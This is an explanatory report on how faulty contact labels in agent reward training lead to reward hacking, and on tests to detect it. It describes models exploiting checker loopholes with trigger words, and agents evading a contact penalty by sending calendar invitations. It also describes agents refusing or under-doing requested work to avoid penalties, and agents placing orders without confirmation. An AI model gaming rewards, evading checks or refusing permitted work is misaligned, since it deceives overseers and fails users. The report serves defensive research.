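Most of the evidence on faulty rewards comes from maths and programming, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong and researchers can add errors on purpose. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here, because a checker's 1 means something good and a contact label's 1 means something bad. A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a label that misses a contact (β), because both let bad behaviour go unpenalised. Rejecting a right answer is like a false alarm (α), since good behaviour is penalised in both cases.

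Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt. After training, it solved the following shares, averaged over five runs:

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
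| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fit the paper's theory, in which the sign of J determines whether the model improves and its size mostly determines how fast. Accepting incorrect programs did somewhat more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same J, which suggests that missed contacts are worse than false alarms. But the gap was only 1.4 points and was measured on one small model.

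Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a larger model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated random errors well on simple Python problems. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers sometimes inverted the verdicts on the whole group. Inverting 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, although the margins of error allow larger losses. Inverting the verdicts on 10% of individual programs lowered the best score more, from 0.900 to 0.864. Annotation errors are more like these individual errors, because different runs of one task can use different tools.

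The same experiments can't show which kind of error is worse. Plesner and colleagues show that, with their method of adding errors to whole groups, swapping the two error rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their results don't cover a checker that always gets the same problems wrong.

Permanent errors seem to do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on maths problems with wrong answer keys and got results 8–10% worse than with clean data. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a database query-writing task. Zhu and Kang argue that earlier results were more optimistic because many of the answers labelled wrong were in fact right. Existing improvements to the training algorithm didn't make up for the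 bad data.

The most relevant experiment compares random errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word:

- When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open its answers with it. Its arithmetic improved for a while and then stopped improving, because almost every answer now earned the full reward.
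- When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

A lower initial error rate did not always lead to a better model. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. This reduced the initial error rate, but the trained model was worse because it had learned to overestimate or underestimate.

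Wrongly rejecting good answers was much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by repeating English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. In an extreme case they describe, a judge tended to approve any response that opened as if it were about to reason, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". They caution that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model and that most tasks were mathematical. They found no training studies of faulty checkers for agents that use tools. The effects probably run in the same direction for contact labels, but they may differ in size.

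### Errors that stay with the tool

Annotation errors are systematic. The combined rule misses every invitation that create_event sends and flags every email to a colleague.

Within a single tool, the label can't distinguish calls that contact third parties from calls that don't, because every call gets the same label. Every call to send_email gets a 1, so α is 100% and β is 0%, while every call to create_event gets a 0, so α is 0% and β is 100%. J is 0 for both tools. The combined rule's J of 0.61 comes entirely from differences between tools, so the reward can teach the agent which tools to avoid but not which people to avoid contacting.

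In one run of a task, the agent emails a message to a client, finishes the task and scores 0.5. In another, it creates a calendar event, adds the client as a guest and puts the message in the notes. The client receives the same information, but the label is 0 and the run scores 1. Training makes the higher-scoring run more likely, whether or not the agent has any notion of avoiding a penalty.

After many such comparisons, the agent's next 100 calls might look like this (the numbers are invented):

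| Tool | Label | Calls before | Contacts before | Calls after | Contacts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web_search | 0 | 30 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| read_mail | 0 | 20 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| save_draft | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| send_email | 1 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| create_event | 0 | 10 | 3 | 24 | 10 |
| run_shell | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **16** | **100** | **11** |

The number of contacts the label catches falls by 92%, from 13 to 1, but real contacts fall by only 31%, from 16 to 11. The false-negative rate rises from 19% to 91% because ten of the remaining eleven contacts are invitations, which the label misses.

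Most figures a developer would normally check have improved. Calls labelled as contact fell from 30 to 6, the false-positive rate fell from 20% to 6%, and the label's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The problem is visible only in β and J. J fell from 0.61 to 0.03, so the label is now almost unrelated to contact.

The correction for random errors doesn't help. Using the old values of α and β, it estimates the number of real contacts in the new log as (6 − 0.20 × 100) / 0.61, or about −23. A count can't be negative, so it is at least obvious that the error rates have changed. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction also failed on wrong answer keys based on a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

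The correction can also create a loophole. It adds 0.17 points to the agent's reward for each call labelled 0, on the assumption that occasional false alarms will cancel the bonus out. But read_mail never causes a false alarm, so an agent could gain a full point by reading six messages it doesn't need. A developer who uses the correction should raise λ and leave out the bonus.

Egashira and colleagues tested many trigger phrases and found that behaviour that was common at the start tended to spread whether or not it went along with success at the task, while rare behaviour tended to spread only if it did. Both factors favour the calendar loophole, since invitations already account for 3 of the 16 contacts and a message sent in an invitation still reaches the client. The loophole is also reliable, because a wrong annotation works on every call. Gupta and Joshi note that a trigger word that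 worked only half the time was not exploited. An agent that can read the annotations could find the loophole even sooner, so it is safer to hide them during training.

Developers can look for these loopholes in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes measuring, task by task and before training, where a set of software tests accepts wrong programs, and then checking how those errors affect training. For contact labels, the developer can list every tool whose label is 0 and ask whether any call to it could reach an outsider. In the office log, this check would find create_event. Correcting its annotation would close the loophole, but it would also penalize the seven calendar calls that reach no outsider. J would still be 0 within each tool, so the agent would still have no reason to prefer writing to a colleague over writing to a stranger.

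### An agent that stops helping

A label with many false alarms can push an agent to do less than the user asked. Suppose the pipeline uses the open-world rule, which labels every web search as contact, and the agent faces a type of question it answers correctly 40% of the time from memory and every time if it makes two searches. With a penalty of 0.5 points per search, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and searching earns 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so training on this reward would teach the agent to guess.

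The combined rule doesn't penalise web searches, but it still penalises requested emails, so an agent can get a higher reward by refusing a task than by doing it, as in the earlier example of the four client quotes. Raising λ to make up for missed contacts makes this worse. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for sending two requested emails cancels the reward for the task, and at λ = 0.82 it exceeds that reward.

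The model that switched to Chinese could avoid an unfair penalty because an answer in Chinese was just as correct. An agent with only one web search tool has no equally good alternative. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve. A contact penalty can be worse, because the agent can avoid it by doing nothing.

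The two failures can happen together. In the invented log, the agent sent less mail of every kind, including mail to colleagues, while its invitations to outsiders more than tripled. Changing λ can't fix both problems, because a lower value weakens the penalty on unwanted emails and a higher value gives the agent more incentive to use the calendar.

### Penalising only unauthorised contact

The most useful change is to bring in the authorisation value, A:

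R = T − λ × Σ L × (1 − A)

On the original log, the combined rule labels 30 calls as contact, and the basic reward subtracts 15 points. Only three of those calls are unauthorised contacts: two emails and the spreadsheet upload. If the pipeline classifies authorisation correctly, and also treats emails to colleagues and harmless shell commands as approved, the new reward subtracts 1.5 points. The agent then loses no points for sending requested emails, however many it sends.

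This removes most of the incentive to stop helping, but it does not fix missed contacts. The fourth unauthorised contact in the log, the invitation that the client received for the user's preparation hour, still has L = 0 and is not penalised, so an agent that has learned not to send unwanted emails could still send unwanted invitations.

### Using annotations to trigger a closer check

A developer can also use annotations only to decide which calls deserve a better label. A cheap rule flags calls, and the execution record, a model judge or a person then decides whether each flagged call was contact. If the two stages make independent errors, the combined error rates are:

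α = α₁ × α₂

β = β₁ + (1 − β₁) × β₂

The subscript 1 stands for the annotation rule and 2 for the closer check. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of non-contacts and 10% of contacts. If it checks the 30 calls that the combined rule flags, α is 1% and β is 27%, so J is 0.72. If it checks the 50 calls that are not read-only, α is 2% and β is 10%, so J is 0.88. The rule with more false alarms is better here because the judge can remove false alarms but doesn't check the calls that the rule missed.

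Unlike an annotation, the judge can also score two emails differently. Within send_email, J ranges from 0 to 0.85, which gives the agent an incentive to take the recipient into account.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar system for maths, which consults a small second model only when the first checker rejects an answer. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. But it doesn't correct wrongly accepted answers, just as checking only flagged calls doesn't find missed contacts.

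To cover *unflagged* calls, the pipeline can check a random share s of them and subtract λ/s from the reward for any unauthorised contact it finds. If it checks one in four, each discovery subtracts 2 points, and the average penalty is still 0.5. Unauthorised contact then carries an expected penalty whichever tool the agent uses, including read-only tools that could leak data in a web address. Checking very few calls makes the reward too noisy, though. At one in 20, a single discovery would subtract 10 points, and the chance of a call being checked would affect the reward more than the task score does.

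Egashira and colleagues tried switching to an accurate checker at every tenth training step. This largely repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but the runs that had collapsed needed an accurate checker at every second step. If contact labels were accurate at only one step in ten, it would be important to scale up the penalty as well. With λ unchanged, the average penalty would be 0.05 points for an unwanted invitation and at least 0.5 for an unwanted email, so the agent would still do better by contacting people through the calendar.

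### Abstaining and weighting

A label rule can return "unknown" for tools such as the shell, but the reward formula still requires a number, and neither 0 nor 1 works well. Leaving out runs that contain an unknown call avoids the problem but wastes a lot of training data. If one call in ten is unknown and a run has ten calls, about 65% of runs will contain at least one unknown call. Sending the unknown calls to the closer check is nearly always better, and the office log has only ten of them.

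Another option is to weight each call's penalty by the share of that tool's calls that were contact in the latest human audit, instead of by 1 or 0. In the office log, that share is 0.6 for send_email, 0.3 for create_event and 0.1 for run_shell. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.30 points for an email, 0.15 for a calendar event and 0.05 for a shell command. The total penalty is 8 points, the same as accurate labels would give for 16 contacts.

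Some evidence favors soft weights over hard decisions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned from the majority vote of its own answers, with help from a checker. Only 25–39% of the answers the checker approved were correct. Using the checker to weight the votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while using it to throw answers out made the results worse.

But a weight per tool is still a fixed label. An email to a colleague is penalized as much as an email to a journalist, and an invitation still gets half the penalty of an email. The weights also go out of date as the agent adapts. After the shift to invitations, the shares would be 0.50 for send_email and 0.42 for create_event, so the penalty for a calendar event should be 0.21 points instead of 0.15. The new share for send_email would also be based on only two calls. Weights are best kept for tools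 whose calls the developer can't check individually.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows each design applied to the original log with λ = 0.5, assuming that the execution record and the authorisation judgments are correct. The ideal reward would penalise only the four unauthorised contacts, for a total penalty of 2 points.

| Design | Unauthorised contacts penalised | Other calls penalised | Points subtracted | Calls needing a closer look |
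|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rule alone | 3 of 4 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Combined rule, unauthorised contact only | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 30 |
| The same, but with shell calls exempt as "unknown" | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Weight by each tool's share of contacts | 4 of 4, but only in part | 36 | 8 | 0, after an audit |
| Not-read-only rule, then execution record, unauthorised contact only | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 50 |

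The last design is clearly the best on this log, especially with random checks of the other 50 calls. If a simulated office already records every message, the developer can read C from that record for all 100 calls. Annotations therefore save much work only when the closer check is done by a model judge or a person, or when the developer hasn't built logging for most of the tools.

Whichever design the developer chooses, the label's errors are worth measuring again during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For contact labels, the developer should also break β down by tool and sample the tools whose use is growing fastest. In the invented log, calls to create_event rose from 10 to 24, and hand-labelling those 24 calls would have uncovered ten of the eleven remaining contacts.

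## Testing what the trained agent learned

An agent trained with a contact penalty may make few labelled contacts because it has learned not to write to outsiders without permission, or only because it has learned to avoid the tools that triggered the penalty. Both agents look the same on the training tasks, so the developer has to change the tools, the annotations or the requests and check whether the agent still avoids writing to outsiders without permission.

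Nobody appears to have published such a test for a contact penalty based on annotations. The closest training experiment uses EffectWorld, the simulated office and shop from *Small agents should know what their tools do*. In it, a small model became much safer with the tools it had practised on but less safe with new ones.

### Training on declared effects

Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych, of the Czech Technical University in Prague, gave every tool in EffectWorld one of four declared effects. Each effect implies a rule for the agent:

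| Effect | Meaning | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events, list emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Create or move an event, complete a task | Read the item before changing it |
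| Destructive | Has an effect that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because it reaches people, who will have read it before anyone can correct it.

A program judges each run by replaying its calls on a fresh copy of the data. It checks that the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, that the agent didn't repeat an action such as paying or sending, and that it read each item before changing it. A run succeeds only if the agent also reaches the goal, reports the right facts and leaves everything else unchanged. A script plays the user. It confirms any proposal, supplies missing details once and otherwise ends the conversation.

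Kovalenko and Redchych trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce example transcripts and involves no reward. They generated 2,988 office tasks with correct solutions and recorded each solution in two formats, one with a single tool call per turn and one with several linked calls in a turn. They added about 15,000 conversations from public tool-use datasets. The main model, Qwen3-4B, has about four billion parameters. Its instructions stated the confirmation rule, but in the standard version it received only the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas, not their declared effects.

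The test tasks came in three sets. The familiar set had 498 new tasks of the nine kinds the model had practised. The hard set had 775 office tasks, many of unfamiliar kinds, with six irrelevant tools added. The shopping set had 547 tasks and 17 tools that never appeared in training.

### Safer with familiar tools, less safe with new ones

On the familiar tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. It asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. Fine-tuning eliminated these unconfirmed calls, and the success rate rose from 53% to 99%. From these results alone, a developer could reasonably conclude that the model had learned to ask before doing anything irreversible.

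In the shop, the original model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls and the fine-tuned model made 24:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success, familiar | Success, hard | Success, shopping | Unconfirmed calls, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Fine-tuned | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Fine-tuned with effects shown and some tools renamed | 99.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
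| Fine-tuned, then given more correct examples | 99.4% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained to prefer good steps to bad ones | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Fine-tuning made the model more capable in the shop but less careful. On tasks that involved buying one item, the original model succeeded 75% of the time, but the fine-tuned versions succeeded far less often, mainly because they paid without asking. In one run, a version made a correct, confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more when the customer was unhappy with the wording of its answer.

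Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that the model had learned to associate confirming with particular tool names. In another version, they wrote each tool's effect into its description, in the style of MCP annotations, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office transcripts. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, but the reduction in safety violations was not statistically significant. The share of purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, though there were only 28 such tasks, so the difference is about five purchases. Because this version changed both the descriptions and the names, even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

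Training the model on examples of mistakes didn't improve success either. Each of the thousands of training pairs had a good next step and a bad one, such as deleting an event when the agent should ask first. Training the model to prefer the good steps reduced unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds to 5, but success in the shop was almost 17 points lower than after the same amount of extra training on correct examples alone. Two methods that directly suppressed the bad steps also lowered success, by 21 and 12 points. All three models would rank above the ordinary fine-tuned model if they were compared only by their number of unconfirmed calls.

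Three other small models also lost caution after training. They made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Part of the increase is because they could barely use the shop at first. One of them, Phi-4-mini, rarely produced a valid tool call before training, so it had few chances to make an unconfirmed one.

### How far the result applies to contact

EffectWorld's declarations are true by construction, because the same researchers wrote the declarations and the tools. The experiment therefore can't show what a model learns from a false declaration, such as a calendar tool wrongly marked closed. It also used no reinforcement learning, and a model that copies correct transcripts has no chance to discover that one route to a client earns more reward than another. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using their replay check as a reward in future work, which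 would be a much closer test.

The models had at most four billion parameters, so a larger one might transfer the habit to new tools better. Each fine-tuned version came from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs by chance. When the researchers repeated one suppression method, unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 16 to 53.

The target behaviour was asking for confirmation, which only partly overlaps with contacting third parties. Deleting something requires confirmation even though it contacts nobody. In EffectWorld, a calendar invitation needs no confirmation, although it contacts the guests. Some tasks in the hard set named a contact by a first name that two people shared. One fine-tuned version never asked which person the user meant, and it invited the wrong one in 22 of 45 scheduling tasks. These runs failed, but they did not count as unconfirmed destructive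 calls because creating an event is classed as a correctable change. A real calendar that emails its guests would already have sent the invitation to the wrong person.

The scripted user makes confirmation look safer than it is. In one example, the scripted user asked the model to reply to someone who had never written. The model noticed, proposed writing to someone else, and sent the message after the scripted user agreed. A real user would probably have said no. Scripted users in tests of a contact penalty should sometimes refuse or change their minds.

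### Preparing a fair comparison

The developer should compare the trained agent with the model before training and with a copy trained on the same tasks for the same time without the contact penalty. Without that copy, the developer might attribute a change to the penalty when any further training would have caused it. The developer should test all three agents on new tasks, taking C from execution records and A from each task's list of authorised contacts so that the label under test isn't used in scoring.

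The tasks also have to give the agent a reason to misbehave. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested whether models would pass customer records to a remote agent when the records were headed "confidential", "public" or nothing at all. Three OpenAI models often wrote to the remote agent, but none of them copied details from the records into those messages, either in 40 runs without a header or in 40 runs with the confidential header. Because the models copied nothing even without a header, these runs can't show whether the confidential header prevents copying.

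Unprompted contact can be almost as rare. In the whistleblowing scenario by Lynch and colleagues, 9 of 260 runs (3.5%) ended in an unauthorised disclosure. A developer would need about 1,300 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved that rate. About 120 runs per agent would be enough on tasks where the untrained agent makes unauthorised contact 30% of the time. Supplier complaints, unanswered emails and meetings that need rearranging are good candidates for such tasks, because a message to an outsider would plausibly help and the user hasn't asked for one.

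These figures assume independent runs. Running twelve tasks ten times each gives much less information than running 120 different tasks once. For this reason, Mahapatra treated the ten records as the sample, even though he ran each record four times under each header.

### Real contact against labelled contact

The simplest test is to count unauthorised contacts per 100 tasks and split them into those the training label catches and those it misses. Counting per task is better than counting per call, because an agent can lower its per-call rate by making 50 extra web searches while sending just as many messages.

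Suppose the results, with invented numbers, are:

| Unauthorised contacts per 100 tasks | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the label | 20 | 2 |
| Missed by the label | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

By the label's count, the agent has improved by 90%, but real contact has fallen by only 40%. The difference comes from displacement, as in the earlier example of an agent that moved from email to calendar invitations. Its size is:

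displaced share = rise in missed contacts / fall in caught contacts

The displaced share here is 8/18, or 44%. If the missed contacts had stayed at 5, the displaced share would be zero, but the agent still wouldn't have learned the rule, because an agent that had learned it would make fewer contacts of both kinds.

The split can't show whether the agent is reading the annotations, recognising the tool's name, or reacting to something else that the penalised tools have in common. The remaining tests change one of these at a time.

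### Renamed tools

The developer can test whether the agent is avoiding a name by renaming send_email to something like dispatch_note or a random code, while leaving the tool's description, schema, annotations and behaviour unchanged. If the agent starts sending unwanted emails again, it had learned to avoid a tool called send_email. Testing in EffectWorld's shop can't isolate this effect, because the shop's tools differ from the office tools in arguments and subject matter as well as names.

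In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained both to answer questions about places using 12 tools, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. With familiar tool names, the fine-tuned copy answered 82% of questions correctly and the reinforcement-learning copy 91%. The researchers then replaced one tool's name at a time with a random code. Accuracy was then 60–68% for the fine-tuned copy and 79–91% for the other, depending on which tool was renamed.

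A harder version kept the tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid the old use, and supplied a new tool for that job. The fine-tuned copy still made 8–23% of its calls to the old tool, compared with 2–8% for the untrained model and 0.1–6% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The last result is encouraging for a contact penalty, which would also use reinforcement learning. But the reward in this experiment was mostly for correct answers, and an agent that ignored the descriptions would often have answered wrongly. A penalty that always falls on the same few tools gives an agent less reason to read their descriptions.

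Only the tool's name should change, because other parts of its definition can affect an agent's choices more. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) had five models choose between pairs of nearly identical tools. When an email tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time. When the field was renamed "receiver", they chose it 35–51% of the time. Tool names had weaker and less consistent effects, and when only the names differed, the models often picked whichever tool came first. The developer should therefore keep the schema fixed and vary the order of the tools so that each appears equally often in each position.

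### Flipped annotations

If the agent can see annotations, the developer can set openWorldHint to false on the email tool while the server keeps delivering mail to anyone. The tool's description should still say that it sends to any address, and the recipient should plainly be an outsider, such as someone at another company's domain. Otherwise the agent could reasonably take the false value to mean that the message would stay inside the company. An agent that has learned the rule should make about as few unauthorised contacts as before.

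The opposite change, marking a harmless tool such as a private notebook as open-world, is also worth testing. If the agent then stops saving notes, it is responding to the annotation field, since nobody outside can read the notes.

Mahapatra's experiment is a good model for this test because the substance of each customer record was the same under every header, and a program searched the outgoing messages for exact matches. Claude Sonnet 5 sent details from the record in 37 of 40 runs under the "public" header and in 5 of 40 without a header. The "public" header raised the count from 0 to 10 for one of the three OpenAI models, from 0 to 5 for another and not at all for the third. None of these models had been trained on the headers for the experiment, so a developer should run the flipped test both before and after training. Unlike openWorldHint, which never gives permission to send anything,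 a "public" header can be a legitimate reason to share a record.

If the application hides annotations from the agent, flipping them after training doesn't change what the agent sees, so the developer can flip them during training instead. For example, two copies of the model could train on the same tasks, with create_event labelled as non-contact for the first and as contact for the second. If only the first copy sends unwanted invitations afterwards, the label caused the difference. This requires a second training run, though a short one on a few tools may be enough.

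### Another route to the same person

An agent's overall behaviour can stay almost the same while its use of one tool falls sharply. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) added a strongly worded caution to a harmless tool that reported a computer's status. The share of runs in which agents used the tool fell from 92.8% to 51.7%, while the share in which they got the information another way rose from 6.7% to 45.0%. By the displacement formula, other routes replaced about 93% of the lost use. Task completion fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 96.7%.

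This was an effect of prompting, since the agents read the caution but were not trained on it. The substitution was also mostly harmless, because the user wanted the information and the agents still got it. But an unwanted message does the same harm whether the agent sends it by the original route or a substitute.

To test for this, the developer can give the agent the same tempting task with three sets of tools: one in which only email can reach the client, one in which only calendar invitations can, and one in which both can. The training label should be 1 for the email tool and 0 for the calendar tool. If the agent stays silent when it has only email but writes to the client when it has only the calendar, it has learned which route isn't penalized. Offering both tools shows which one it prefers, but the calendar-only version is more informative because the agent can't choose email and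 leave its use of the calendar untested.

The same tests should cover shared documents, web forms and shell commands if the agent will have access to them once deployed. A person should also read a sample of the runs to look for messages that the agent persuaded a colleague to pass on.

### Tasks that need a message

An agent can pass every test described so far by doing nothing. In an extreme case from EffectWorld, the researchers trained Falcon3-3B, another small model, with extra examples in which the right response was to decline because the necessary tool was missing. In the shop, its calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01 and it committed no safety violations, but it succeeded on only 17% of tasks, compared with 35% after the standard training.

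Tests on familiar tasks can hide this problem. The public conversations in the first version of the EffectWorld data included stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". The model trained on this data solved 99% of familiar tasks, but on a standard outside test of tool use, it made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. It often denied having the tool it had just been given.

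At least a third of the test tasks should require contact with an outsider. It helps to write them in pairs that differ only in whether the user has authorised the contact, such as "Reply to the landlord and accept Tuesday" and "Draft a reply to the landlord and I'll send it". An agent that sends the first reply and only drafts the second must be responding to the user's instructions.

The developer should also count unnecessary questions. When users in EffectWorld asked the agent to cancel an event and said it didn't need to check with them, the original Qwen3-4B succeeded on 32% of the tasks and the fine-tuned model succeeded on all of them. Training therefore made the model better at acting on permission given in advance, at least with familiar tools.

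Some test tasks should contain the usual signs of contact with a third party but require no contact, such as a request to count the emails from a client. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to call tools because of superficial cues in the request, and these cues increased unneeded calls by up to 39%. The effect appeared only after an agent had learned to use the tool reliably, so a developer who finds nothing early in training should test again at the end.

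### Telling the label from the rule

The table shows invented results for how often agents that had learned different things might send a message in 100 runs of each test. In this example, the reward penalised only unauthorised contact, the email tool was labelled 1 and the calendar tool was labelled 0.

| Test | Before training | Learned the rule | Follows the annotation | Avoids the tool's name | Does less of everything |
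|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested message, tools as in training | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, email tool renamed | 30 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| The same, email tool marked closed | 30 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, only the calendar available | 25 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Message that the user requested | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 10 |

The clearest sign that the agent learned the label instead of the rule is that unwanted contact returns when the label changes but the recipient, message and user's instructions stay the same. If the agent can see annotations, this would appear as a jump in unwanted contact when the email tool is marked closed. If it can't, the best evidence is a jump when only the calendar is available, preferably confirmed by training two copies of the agent with different labels. A jump after only renaming a tool shows that the agent learned the tool's name instead of the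 rule.

Real agents will probably fall between these columns. Training cut unwanted contact from 30 runs to 2. If it rises to 12 when the email tool is marked closed, then 10 of the 28 runs of improvement, or about 36%, depended on the annotation.

More training with the same label would probably strengthen a shortcut, so the developer should correct the label or vary the tools first. Lv and colleagues added varied tool names and documentation, unexpected results and impossible tasks to their supervised fine-tuning examples. This reduced the loss of accuracy in their forbidden-tool test from 50% of the normal level to 4%, while the new names and documentation alone reduced it to 15%. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a model judged whether each call was necessary, and a reward based on its judgments suppressed the unneeded calls without hurting task performance.

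A developer who tries these remedies should keep some names, tools and routes out of training and use them in the final test, as Lv and colleagues did with their test variations. An agent trained on every variation may only have learned a longer list of tools to avoid.
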